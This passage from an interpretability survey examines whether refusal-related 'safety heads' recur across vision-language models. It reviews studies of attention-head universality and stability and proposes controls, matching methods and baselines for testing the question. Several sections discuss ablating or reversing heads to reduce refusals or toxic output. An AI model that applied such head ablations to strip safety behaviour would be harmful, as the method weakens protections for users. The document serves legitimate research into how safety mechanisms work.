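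### Cross-attention in BLIP and self-attention in LLaVA

How a model combines vision and language may also affect which specialised heads it has. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman et al., 2025) compared BLIP with LLaVA-1.5-7B. LLaVA's self-attention heads process image patches and words as one sequence. BLIP keeps the image separate and has cross-attention heads, which take their queries from the text and their keys and values from the image.

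The researchers used pairs of images that differ mainly in one respect, such as a puppy or a goat lying on grass, and asked the model to choose between two answers. They then patched activations from the run with the correct image into the run with the other one. In a parallel test, they changed the answer options in the text. They repeated this for objects, actions, states such as "modern", and facial expressions.

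A head counted as "universal" if its effect was consistently more than two standard deviations above the average across the three tasks. The term therefore refers to tasks within one model, not to heads shared between models. BLIP had three such heads. One attended to the object named in the text, one attended away from it, and one reduced attention to outliers, which are uninformative patches that many heads attend to very strongly. In LLaVA, the seven heads that mattered for both text and images all appeared to reduce attention to outliers.

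Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that cross-attention heads ground words in the image and LLaVA's self-attention heads do not. This is a reason to expect VLMs with different architectures to have different specialised heads, but the models were not tested in the same way. The study examined attention to the image from the correct answer word in BLIP, but from the last token of the prompt in LLaVA. A head that links a word to an object might not show that behaviour at the last token. The models also differ in size and training, so the type of attention may not explain the difference in results.

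The role of one of BLIP's heads also depended on the data. It attended away from the named object in most tasks but suppressed outliers in pictures of faces. A safety head might likewise have one role for weapons and another for self-harm, and a test on a single category would not reveal this.

### Heads for perception and reasoning in six models

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, searched for heads specialised for each of eight functions, including object recognition, recall of knowledge and mathematical reasoning. Their dataset, CogVision, breaks 1,409 questions about images into 5,744 smaller steps, each labelled with one function. They studied two models each from the InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma families, and trained a probe on every head to recognise which function the model was using.

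In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7% of heads exceeded 90% accuracy for any of the functions. Such heads were similarly sparse in the other five models, and the researchers describe them as universal. This loosely supports the presence claim, but it does not match the heads of one model with those of another. Each probe also received the average output of all heads in the same layer, so a head could score well because its neighbours carried the information.

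The results of masking the selected heads were more mixed. On CogVision, it usually hurt performance more than masking random heads did. The table shows accuracy on two other benchmarks, with 200 questions each, before and after masking heads for object and scene recognition (on OK-VQA) or mathematical reasoning (on Clevr-Math).

| Model | OK-VQA | Clevr-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54% → 7% | 94% → 0% |
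| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55% → 55% | 70% → 59% |
| InternVL3-2B | 46% → 44% | 20% → 29% |
| InternVL3-8B | 51% → 53% | 93% → 13% |
| Gemma 2B | 21% → 18% | 14% → 14% |
| Gemma 4B | 20% → 21% | 14% → 13% |

Jiang and colleagues' figures don't support their claim of a significant drop across all models. Masking the recognition heads had a large effect only in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Masking the mathematics heads had a large effect in two models, while accuracy in three others was already too low to fall much. Heads can therefore have very different causal effects in models with similar probe maps, even within the Qwen2.5-VL family. The same could be true of safety heads, since Zheng and colleagues' detectors worked in three VLMs but their ablation results covered only LLaVA.

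*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) scores each head by how well the directions for a chosen set of words, such as colours, account for its output. The score does not depend on head numbers, so researchers can apply it to any model. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, reversing the output of 16 heads removed nearly all colour words from image captions while keeping at least 80% of the original caption quality. Random heads from the same layers had much less effect. The paper reports similar trends in LLaVA-NeXT-13B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

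Basile and colleagues also applied the method to offensive language in the text-only model Mistral-7B. Reversing 32 selected heads reduced the number of toxic responses by 34% on one set of prompts and 51% on another, while reversing random heads increased it by 13% on the first set and reduced it by 5% on the second. The selected heads affect the words a model writes, but they may have no role in refusing a request. Their method would also miss heads like Frank's gates, which are supposed to work mainly by influencing later heads.

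### Gaze heads across architectures

Gaze heads attend to the part of an image that the model is currently describing. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, found them with comic strips of six panels. They asked the model about each panel in turn and measured how much attention each head paid to the right one:

$$\mathrm{GazeScore}(h) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A^{h}_{k,k}$$

where $A^h_{k,k}$ is the attention from the last prompt token to panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$. They then forced the highest-scoring heads to attend to one panel and checked whether the model described that panel. Guessing would succeed 16.7% of the time. The table shows the number of heads that worked best in each model.

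| Model | Heads redirected | Described the chosen panel | Same number of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 10 | 68.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75 | 72.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 83.1% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 500 | 70.2% | 12.0% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 100 | 68.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90 | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 140 | 62.7% | 31.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 160 | 39.0% | 13.8% |
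| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 100 | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| Bunny-3B | 10 | 8.3% | 0.0% |

This is much stronger evidence of recurrence than exists for safety heads, because it comes from the same score and the same causal test in every model. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the heads found with comics also worked on photographs. Redirecting them made the model name the chosen object 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for other heads. The heads found with comics are self-attention heads, so Golovanevsky and colleagues' results for LLaVA don't extend to self-attention in general.

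Gaze heads are not universal. Gandikota and Bau suggest that they form only if developers train the vision encoder together with the language model. Bunny and Ovis1.5, for example, use the same type of encoder, but Bunny's was kept frozen while Ovis1.5's was trained further. The researchers present this as a hypothesis because the models also differ in language backbone and image resolution. The two groups are also less sharply divided than the success rates suggest. Compared with random heads, gaze heads add 32 points in InternVL3.5-8B and 25 in LLaVA-1.5-13B.

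The number of heads needed rises with model size in Qwen3-VL, from 10 of 448 (2%) in the 2B model to 500 of 4,096 (12%) in the 32B model. This fits Frank's finding that single heads tend to matter less in larger models. But the pattern may not hold in every family, since in LLaVA-1.5 the number only rises from 150 in the 7B model to 160 in the 13B model.

Across models, the heads tend to lie in the second half of the network, but those in LLaVA-1.5 are more spread out and include some in early layers.

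Here, too, the heads identified depend on the test used. Gandikota and Bau compared their ranking of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B with rankings from two earlier methods for finding heads that attend to images. Among the top ten heads in each ranking, one pair of rankings shared a single head and the other pairs shared none. Among the top 100, each pair shared 26 to 43 heads, compared with about nine expected by chance.

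Two tests can agree much more closely when they target the same step. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) used a different task to identify 32 heads that read the image region about to be described. Of these, 23 were in the published list of the top 100 gaze heads, compared with about three expected by chance. Most of the heads that the study linked to other steps were not on that list. Safety heads have not been confirmed in this way, by a second group that starts from a different task and finds largely the same heads.

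### What inheritance predicts for safety heads

If safety heads behave like retrieval heads, a VLM's safety heads for text requests should mostly be in the same positions as its parent language model's. Neither *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* nor Zheng and colleagues report this comparison, and Li, Wang and colleagues did not test safety heads, so the prediction may still be untested. The prediction is weaker for pictures of harmful scenes, because even retrieval heads differ considerably between text and images.

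The analogy also has a weakness, because developers usually teach refusal after pretraining. Retrieval heads can form before anyone adds vision, since pretraining on long documents rewards a model for finding relevant information. A VLM that starts from a pretrained base model, as InternVL3 does, inherits little training in refusal and has to learn most of it during its own later training. The chat model from the same base learns refusal separately, so the two could use different heads even though they began with identical weights.

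A VLM that starts from a chat model is more likely to inherit safety heads. LLaVA-1.5, for example, starts from Vicuna, which already refuses some harmful requests. Even then, vision training could change how much the model relies on each head. The stability of retrieval heads in Gemma 3 is only partial evidence that safety heads would also be stable, because there was no particular reason to expect instruction tuning to change retrieval heads, whereas safety training directly changes how a model responds to harmful requests.

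Whether a VLM inherits safety heads from its parent language model may depend on what those heads do. Zhou and colleagues' hybrid of Llama 2 and its chat model suggests that heads that pick out harmful words already exist before safety training. If so, a VLM could inherit them even from a base model. Heads that turn this information into a refusal are more likely to depend on later training, so a comparison between parent and child should test recognition and refusal separately.

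## Whether attention heads recur when models are trained separately

Researchers need models that started from different random weights to test whether training produces the same heads again or models inherit them. The standard examples of heads that recur in such models are induction heads and successor heads, both found in text-only models.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before. If a text mentions "Marlow Quint" and later "Marlow" again, the head makes "Quint" a more likely next word. The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Quint" therefore contains information about the "Marlow" before it, which lets the induction head attend to that position from the later "Marlow" and raise the probability of "Quint".

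Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and ran over 50,000 head ablations. They found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, in models of all sizes that have more than one layer. They also argue that these heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context, but their evidence is causal only in small models and mainly correlational in large ones.

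Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removed induction heads from three larger models, each with 16 layers numbered from zero. The test used sequences of random tokens in which one pair of tokens begins to repeat. Xu selected every head that gave the correct token at least 50 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly.

| Model | Induction heads | Accuracy, intact | Without these heads | Without as many random heads |
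|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | L4.H4, L7.H0, L7.H1 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | L2.H11, L4.H12, L12.H8 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | L5.H10, L7.H0, L9.H8, L12.H14 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

All three models have a few such heads, though not in the same places. The ablation results are less consistent. OLMo's 1% is only 20 of 2,000 sequences, and removing random heads from OLMoE also eliminated most of its accuracy. The contrast with random removal is clearest in Pythia, but the control there used only one random set of heads. When Xu removed larger random sets from Pythia, accuracy ranged from 0.7% to 36%.

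### Successor heads

A successor head turns an item in an ordered sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second". Gould and colleagues tested for this using a model's weights alone. For a word $t$, they computed

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E\, t)$$

where $W_E$ turns the word into a vector, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the first feed-forward block, $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $W_U$ turns the result into a score for every possible next token. A head succeeds on "Monday" if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. If it succeeds on more than half of the words in eight kinds of sequence, it counts as a successor head.

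Gould and colleagues found successor heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The finding is convincing because the test has a fixed pass mark, so a model could have failed it, and a head is very unlikely to pass by luck. The test also uses no prompts, so a head cannot pass by responding to the style of a dataset.

In Pythia-1.4B, the researchers also trained a linear probe to read the last digit of a number from the successor head's input. For 94 of 102 items from other sequences, such as months and letters, the same probe correctly gave the last digit of the item's position. The input therefore represents "2" and "February" in partly the same way, and the researchers saw similar representations in other models.

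The numbers from 1 to 200 make up about two thirds of the basic word list, so a head might pass the test by doing well only on numbers. The calculation also assumes that the head attends to the right word.

Both examples support the presence claim and, to a lesser degree, the mechanism claim. Neither shows that a head has the same address or depth in different models. Safety heads may also recur less reliably, because companies train refusal on different data, whereas copying and counting help every language model predict ordinary text.

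### Training the same model again

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* measures how much attention heads recur when only the random seed changes. The researchers trained 1,210 small GPT-like text models. They trained 50 for each of 24 configurations with two, four or eight layers, and five for each of two versions of the 12-layer GPT-2-small.

They scored each head's stability as follows:

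1. Pick one trained copy $m$ as the anchor, and one head $h$ in it.
2. Run the anchor and another copy $n$ on the same 100 prompts, and record how much attention each head pays from every token to every other.
3. Compare $h$ with each head $h'$ in the same layer of the other copy, using the cosine similarity of their attention weights, averaged over the prompts.
4. Keep the highest similarity.
5. Repeat this for all the other copies and average the results.

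For $N$ copies and a set of prompts $\mathcal{P}$, the score is

$$S(h) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\ \max_{h'}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \cos\!\big(A^{m}_{h}(p),\ A^{n}_{h'}(p)\big)$$

where $A^{m}_{h}(p)$ contains the attention weights of head $h$ in copy $m$ on prompt $p$. If the best match is 0.9 in one copy and 0.7 in another, the head's stability is 0.8.

In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. The least stable layer in the eight- and 12-layer models was usually 40% to 80% of the way through the model. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. When the researchers allowed a head to match any layer of the other copy, most heads still matched best with one in the same layer, but middle-layer heads more often matched best with one in a neighbouring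 layer.

Adding weight decay, which keeps a model's weights from growing too large, made heads clearly more stable in the eight- and 12-layer models and barely changed how well the models predicted text. Developers usually train large language models with weight decay, so the results without it may understate how stable heads are in those models. But large models also have many more layers, which could reduce stability.

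The researchers also removed heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In deeper layers, the heads that mattered most tended to be less stable. The correlations within layers are small and noisy, so this is only weak evidence that the most important heads are hard to find again in a separately trained copy.

### How much a score of 0.70 means

A stability of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of heads have a counterpart. Attention weights are never negative, and the first token can attend only to itself, so even very different heads have some similarity. Suppose one head always attends to the current token and another spreads its attention evenly. On a prompt of $T$ tokens, their cosine similarity is

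$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{T}\right)}$$

which is 0.68 for five tokens and 0.30 for 50. The researchers found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from five to 50 tokens, and some of that fall may come from this arithmetic.

The high scores in early layers may partly reflect redundancy. Heads within an early or late layer resembled each other more than heads within a middle layer did, so a head there has several good candidates to match. The score also allows many heads in one copy to match the same head in another. The paper's stated aim is to compare what heads attend to and what they write, but the score covers only attention, so two heads that attend to the same word could match even if they write different things about it.

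The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. The researchers measured its stability with centred kernel alignment, which checks whether prompts with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in another. This scale differs from the one used for heads, so the size of the gap means little, but a more stable residual stream makes sense because the outputs of different sets of heads can add up to similar totals. This could also explain why several VLMs have a similar kind of verdict direction without having matching heads.

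### First layer or last layers, depending on the seed

Attention patterns can differ between copies of a model without affecting any particular task. To test whether the heads that support one ability change position between copies, Xu trained six copies of an eight-layer, 51-million-parameter model, each from a different random seed. Each copy learned to recall a secret code from earlier in a text. Xu then looked for heads whose output began to vary with the prompt's content as the copy learned the task.

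In one copy, the selected heads were four heads in the first layer. Removing them late in training lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other first-layer heads made no difference. In the other five copies, the selected heads were all in the last three layers, and no two copies had the same set.

In a second copy, removing the four late heads selected there lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%. Removing the four first-layer heads with the same numbers as in the first copy lowered it to 25%. Xu concludes that both copies use these four heads. Head numbers are arbitrary in separately trained models, so this would be a strange coincidence. Xu reports no test with other first-layer heads in the second copy, so removing any four of them might lower accuracy by a similar amount.

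Son and colleagues found refusal heads late in Llama and Qwen and earlier in Gemma, but the experiment with six seeds suggests caution about attributing that difference to model family. If two of the six copies are picked at random, there is a one in three chance that the heads are in the first layer of one and in the last three layers of the other. A difference of that size can therefore arise within one model family, at least in a very small model.

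Changing the training data partway through training had much less effect than changing the seed. Xu followed a 124-million-parameter model whose training switched from one collection of web text to another. The same five induction heads passed the test before and after the switch. The two collections were similar and the second phase was short, but the result agrees with the evidence that VLMs keep most of the retrieval heads of their parent language models.

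### Three models with different important heads

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B on four tasks. One was completing the sentence about John giving Mary a drink, which Gong and colleagues used to study backup heads. On this task, all three models gave the recipient's name a higher score than the giver's for nearly every prompt.

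Xu selected heads by what they attend to. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one. Name-mover heads attend from the end of the sentence to the recipient's name, and S-inhibition heads attend to the giver's name to suppress it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing each group.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
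|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The most important group is different in each model, so models that perform the same task about equally well can depend on different types of head, as well as on heads in different places.

However, the models have more in common than the table suggests. Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE didn't change its accuracy, but it shrank the recipient's lead over the giver from 3.95 to 0.95 on the model's internal scale. S-inhibition heads therefore affect accuracy or this lead in all three models. Pythia depends more on previous-token heads, but it also uses name-mover and S-inhibition heads. Removing both of these types together lowered its accuracy by 53 points and made it favour the wrong name on average.

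Xu also states that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model have the same most important group of heads with a similar effect. The results for another task, remembering which of two people lives in which city, don't fit this claim. Previous-token heads mattered most in both OLMo and OLMoE, and removing them lowered each model's accuracy by about 41% of its original value. The results may be similar because the two models have similar training data and designs.

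The study's successor task also shows that results depend heavily on how heads are identified. Xu looked for heads that attend to the latest item in a sequence, whereas Gould and colleagues checked a head's output. The top candidate in Pythia 1B gave 91% of its attention to the previous item and only 7% to the latest one. Pythia's successor heads may work differently, or the attention test may have picked out the wrong heads. In OLMoE, removing the top five candidates reduced accuracy less than removing random heads did on average.

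Xu had only one trained copy of each 1B model and acknowledges that the most important group might change with the random seed. The study therefore shows that the three models differ, but not whether the cause is their architecture, data or random starting weights.

### Many circuits in one model

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers studied a copying task of the kind that induction heads perform, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used an automated search to look for a circuit, meaning a small set of connections between heads and feed-forward blocks that could do the task. They repeated the search with common words, rare words and fresh samples of each, which gave 75 circuits.

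In Pythia-1.4B, most of the variation between circuits came from the search itself rather than from word frequency. Two circuits found with words of different frequency shared about 37% of the connections that appeared in either, and two found with different samples of equally common words shared only 38%.

The differences also had little effect on what the circuits could do. Some connections appeared only in the circuit for one frequency band. Adding them to the core shared by all the circuits improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In the models above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve nearly all of the circuits' performance.

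A method that never detects differences would give the same result. To rule this out, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for each rule. In these six models, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the method can detect two mechanisms when they exist.

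This doesn't refute Xu's finding, because Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits only within each model. Noise in the search could explain why two models appear to use different individual connections, but it doesn't easily explain why a whole group of heads makes an 82-point difference in one model and none in another. Redundancy is a better explanation, since models with the same alternative routes could rely on different ones.

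Xu's evidence bears more directly on differences between models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is more useful as a warning that two lists of safety heads can differ just because the search was noisy.

### What a mismatch between two families would mean

A mismatch between the safety heads of two VLM families is weak evidence by itself that the families differ, because two copies of the same VLM trained from different seeds might match just as poorly. No baseline for such copies appears to exist for safety heads in VLMs. Suppose the heads of two families had an average best match of 0.60 in the middle layers. If the two copies also matched at about 0.60, the difference between the families would explain little of the low score. The score would be good evidence that the families have different heads if the copies matched at 0.95.

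A close match is easier to interpret. If heads tend to diverge even between copies of one model, then heads that pass the same strict test in unrelated families are good evidence of recurrence. The results for successor heads are therefore persuasive even without a comparison between seeds.

The stability scores themselves can't serve as the missing baseline. They come from text-only models with at most 124 million parameters and no safety training, whereas most VLMs in studies of safety heads have about 7 billion. Prompts in the main set were also at most about 80 tokens long, while a single image can take up several hundred positions in a VLM.

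The scores also don't apply to models of the same lineage. For example, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B both descend from Qwen2.5, so if their safety heads didn't match, the random seed of pretraining could not be the reason. Later training would be the more likely cause.

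## What evidence would show that safety heads are universal

Visual retrieval heads find the part of an image that a question refers to. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) calls them universal because masking the top-ranked heads greatly lowered accuracy in all eleven VLMs tested, while masking random heads had little effect. If masking top-ranked safety heads reduced refusals in the same way, that would support the claim that safety heads are present across VLMs. It wouldn't show whether they make up a similar share of each model's heads, sit at similar depths or work by the same steps. To test that, researchers would need to choose models deliberately, measure them all in the same way, match heads between them and make predictions in advance.

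### Counting lineages instead of model names

Six of the ten VLMs in Li and colleagues' study are Qwen models, although they describe the ten as six architecture families. Two more are InternVL3.5 models, whose language backbone they don't name. InternVL3 started from Qwen2.5. If InternVL3.5 also starts from a Qwen model, all of the VLMs except Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.1V derive from one developer's language models.

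The three main models in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* have the same problem, because Qwen2.5-VL-32B and InternVL3-8B both have Qwen2.5 backbones.

| Models | Number | Families by name | Developers of the language backbones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron study | 10 | 6 | 3, if InternVL3.5 starts from Qwen |
| Tracing study, main models | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Tracing study, all models | 8 | 5 | 3 |

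Models with backbones from the same developer don't always share weights. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and InternVL3-8B both use Qwen backbones, but the first has 64 layers and the second has 28, so they must come from different pretrained models and can't have inherited the same heads. Qwen's developers probably trained both backbones on similar data, though, so agreement between them is weak evidence about models trained elsewhere. A test should therefore report how many separately pretrained language models it covers, so that inherited heads aren't counted as recurrence. It should also report how many developers trained them, since a pattern found in one company's models may come from its training recipe. Even different developers aren't fully independent, because they train on overlapping web text.

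The choice of unit strongly affects the statistics. Suppose a model's most important safety head has a one in three chance of lying in the middle third of the layers by luck. The probability that this happens in every model is then 1 in 59,049 for ten independent models, but 1 in 27 for three.

Comparing models of several sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe separates the effect of size from that of the developer. Qwen3-VL-2B, 8B and 32B come close to being such a set, but we would need a second set from another developer to show that a trend isn't specific to Qwen. Ideally, all the models in a set would also be trained on the same amount of data, unlike Gemma-2 2B and 9B.

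An adapted VLM may have inherited its safety heads from its text-only parent, so researchers should rank the parent's heads too. They should also test a strictly native model, which has no such parent. If safety heads appeared only in adapted models, they would be left over from text-only training rather than something every VLM learns.

Testing the same model before and after safety training also guards against mistaking a head that formed earlier for a product of that training. A head may pick out violent words long before the model is trained to refuse anything. It could recur in every model because all of them were trained on the same kinds of text, and its recurrence would then not be evidence of how safety training works.

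Finally, the test needs at least one VLM trained twice from different random seeds, as a baseline for how closely heads can match when only the seed differs. If pretraining twice costs too much, researchers could repeat only the later training, but that would overstate how similar separately pretrained copies are.

### One measurement for every model

In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) show how much small choices in a test matter. They ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by how much each attended to the relevant part of an image, changing one detail of the test at a time.

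| What changed | Heads shared by the two top-100 lists |
|---|---|
| Only the sample of data | 96 to 99 |
| The collection of images | 84 (median) |
| The type of question | 55 (median) |
| The tokens whose attention counts | 49 (median) |

Two research groups could therefore study the same model and disagree about half of its heads. If they studied different models, they might mistake the effect of their different pipelines for a difference between model families. Using one pipeline for every model avoids that error.

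The heads' measured effect also depended on which tokens were used to select and block them. Kadir and Sonntag blocked the selected heads from attending to the image and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Blocking heads selected by the question tokens' attention had an effect, but blocking those selected by the last prompt token's attention had almost none. Even the heads with the largest effect had none when they were blocked only at the last token. Li and colleagues' neuron search and Zheng and colleagues' probes both used activations from only the last position, so a better test would measure heads at every position.

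A head should also count as a safety head only if different methods agree on it. Kadir and Sonntag also tried steering, which forces heads to attend to one region and checks whether the answer follows. None of the groups they selected steered the model better than random heads from the same layers. This weakens the evidence for gaze heads, because Gandikota and Bau validated them by steering and compared them with only one random group. It doesn't overturn Gandikota and Bau's result, since the tasks differed and a small pilot suggested that some selected heads stand out under weaker steering.

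One random group is too few because random groups vary so much. On a scale where zero means no steering effect, random groups from the same layers scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84. With $R$ random groups, of which $b$ do at least as well as the selected heads, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With 20 groups, the p-value cannot fall below about 0.048. To reach the 5% level in each of 12 models after correcting for 12 tests, researchers would need at least 239 groups per model.

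Random heads from the same layers may still be a weak control if the selected heads simply attend more strongly to the image. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), which studies how VLMs compare two images, pairs each selected head with a control head that has about the same amount of attention from one image to the other, excluding the heads that score highest for the function under study. A test of safety heads could use controls from the same layers that pay about as much attention to the harmful content.

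A further control helps distinguish a loss of safety from general damage to the model. Kadir and Sonntag masked groups likely to disrupt the model, including whole layers. These groups scored at most 0.025 on the necessity measure, compared with about 0.125 for the best selected group. A refusal test should include similar groups and check the model's answers to harmless requests.

Text, pictures of harmful scenes and pictures of harmful words each need a separate test. Li and colleagues found that when each picture came with the same neutral question, InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of pictures of harmful scenes and 89.2% of pictures containing the harmful request as text. For GLM-4.1V, the rates were 10.4% and 61.7%. If a test combined the two kinds of picture, researchers could mistake heads that read words for heads that recognise dangerous scenes.

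To remove a head, researchers should replace its output with its average output or its output on matched harmless requests, since an unfamiliar value can itself cause damage. They should also check how much the replacement disturbs the model. When Li and colleagues patched single neurons, the residual-stream vectors kept 99.5% to 99.9% of their length on average, but replacing a whole head would probably change them more. Self-repair can hide backup heads, so repeating the search after removing the first set would reduce the risk of missing them.

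The main outcome should be whether the model's written answers still refuse, because internal scores and stock phrases can change while the model goes on refusing. A language model can judge the answers, but people need to check a sample. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, one author and the automatic judge agreed on whether an answer warned of a safety risk in 82 of 100 cases. With that much disagreement, a difference of a few points between two models may mean little.

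### What counts as one head

Grouped-query attention, in which heads share keys and values, also makes heads harder to count. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads by the usual count, but they form only 288 groups of four.

Elhelo and Geva (2024) found in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* that heads in the same group in Llama 3.1 often carry out the same or similar operations, such as turning a country into its capital. Four safety heads from one group may therefore be closer to one independent finding than to four.

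The overlap to expect by chance depends on whether heads are selected individually or in groups. Suppose two lists each contain 32 of Qwen3-8B's heads. If the heads were chosen independently, the lists would share four or more about 1% of the time. If each list consisted of eight complete groups of four, they would share at least one group, and therefore at least four heads, about 20% of the time.

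The share of heads that are safety heads also depends on whether a study counts individual heads or groups of heads that share keys and values. Twelve safety heads make up 1% of Qwen3-8B's heads, but they could belong to as few as three groups (1% of all groups) or as many as twelve (4%). A study that compares this model with Llama 2 7B, where each head has its own keys and values, should report both counts.

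Grouping also limits how researchers can reorder heads without changing what the model computes. They can reorder the heads within a group or reorder whole groups, but they can't move one head into another group unless it keeps its original keys and values. Matching should therefore compare groups as well as individual heads.

### Matching heads between models

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) measures how similar the important heads are for two languages within each model, then compares those similarity values between models. This avoids comparing head positions directly across models. Researchers could do the same for text and image harm. If the two kinds of harm shared most of their important heads in every VLM, the models would have that feature of their organisation in common, but researchers still wouldn't know which head in one model corresponds to which head in another.

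Attention patterns offer a more direct comparison. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compares attention token by token, which works for copies of one model on the same prompt. It doesn't work for VLMs that represent images with different numbers of tokens, such as Gemma-3-12B, which uses 256 per image, and InternVL3-8B, which uses up to 1,792. Researchers could instead add up each head's attention to a few regions, such as the harmful phrase, the rest of the question, the dangerous object and the rest of the image. Two heads with totals of (0.6, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1) for those regions would be a plausible match, though the totals don't show what each head adds to the residual stream.

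Weights show more about what a head can write. Each head writes to a limited set of directions in the residual stream, called a subspace. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure how far two such subspaces overlap:

$$\mathrm{PK}(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{S}') = \sum_{i=1}^{d_h} \cos^2\theta_i$$

Here $d_h$ is the width of a head and the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the subspaces. The result is $d_h$ for identical subspaces and zero for orthogonal ones. For random subspaces of a residual stream with $d$ entries, the average is $d_h^2/d$. With heads of width 128 and a residual stream of 4,096 entries, the average is 4, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Overlaps between real heads vary more than those between random subspaces, so pairs of unrelated heads from the same model would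 make a better baseline.

The projection kernel is a limited way to match safety heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested it only within models of under a billion parameters. In GPT-2 small, a pair of heads with the same known function overlapped more than a pair without a shared function about 81% of the time, so the kernel is useful but far from decisive. Grouped-query attention also produces ties, because heads in the same group have identical key and value subspaces.

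The kernel's most serious limit is that it can only compare subspaces of the same space. It is undefined for models whose residual streams have different widths, and it means little for separately trained models of equal width because their coordinates differ. Fitting a linear map between the two residual streams would help, but errors in the map would lower the score.

Within a lineage, the kernel can measure how much a head's weights changed when developers added vision or safety training. A high score would show only that the weights changed little, and the model might still rely on the head much more or much less than its parent did.

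The kernel could also help compare models from different lineages if researchers applied it within each model. Yamagiwa and colleagues use it to find pairs of heads in which the later head reads what the earlier one writes. Researchers could use it to measure whether a suspected gate head writes to the directions that its amplifier heads read, and then compare that connection across models.

Heads in models of different widths can also be compared through the vocabulary. Elhelo and Geva use a head's weights to calculate how strongly it links each input word to each output word, much as Gould and colleagues did in their test for successor heads. They score a head on an operation, such as naming a country's capital, by the share of word pairs, such as France and Paris, in which the second word is among the top scores for the first. In the four language models they compared, the strongest heads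 for a given operation had similar scores. Removing the country-to-capital heads from Pythia 12B reduced its accuracy at naming capitals from 97% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95%.

A safety version of this method could use pairs of harmful words and refusal words. It would find heads that turn a harmful word directly into refusal words but miss those that work by influencing other heads, as Frank's gates are supposed to. The method also covers early layers poorly, and image patches aren't in the vocabulary.

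Relative depth is the easiest property to compare across models, but it is the weakest evidence that safety heads are universal, because heads with different functions can sit at the same depth. *RECAP* (2026) studies heads that attend back to the image while a VLM reasons, and finds that the top ones cluster in the middle third of the layers in every language backbone tested. A safety head in the middle third would match these heads on depth as well as it would match another safety head there.

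Profiles of causal effects are harder to produce but more informative. Researchers would replace one head's output at a time and record the change in several outcomes, such as refusals of harmful text, refusals of harmful images, refusals of harmless requests and accuracy on ordinary image questions. Heads with changes of (−12, −3, 0, 0) and (−8, −2, 0, 0) percentage points, in that order, have proportional profiles, so they may serve the same function at different strengths. A head with (−12, −3, 0, −30) mainly affects accuracy on ordinary image questions.

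These profiles can make an argument circular. If researchers select safety heads by their effect on refusals and then match them across models by the same effect, the heads will match by construction. Researchers should therefore match heads by their attention patterns and their effects on harmless tasks, and use refusals only for the final check. They should also match heads one-to-one, so that several heads in one model can't all match the same head in another.

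### Predicting a model nobody has examined

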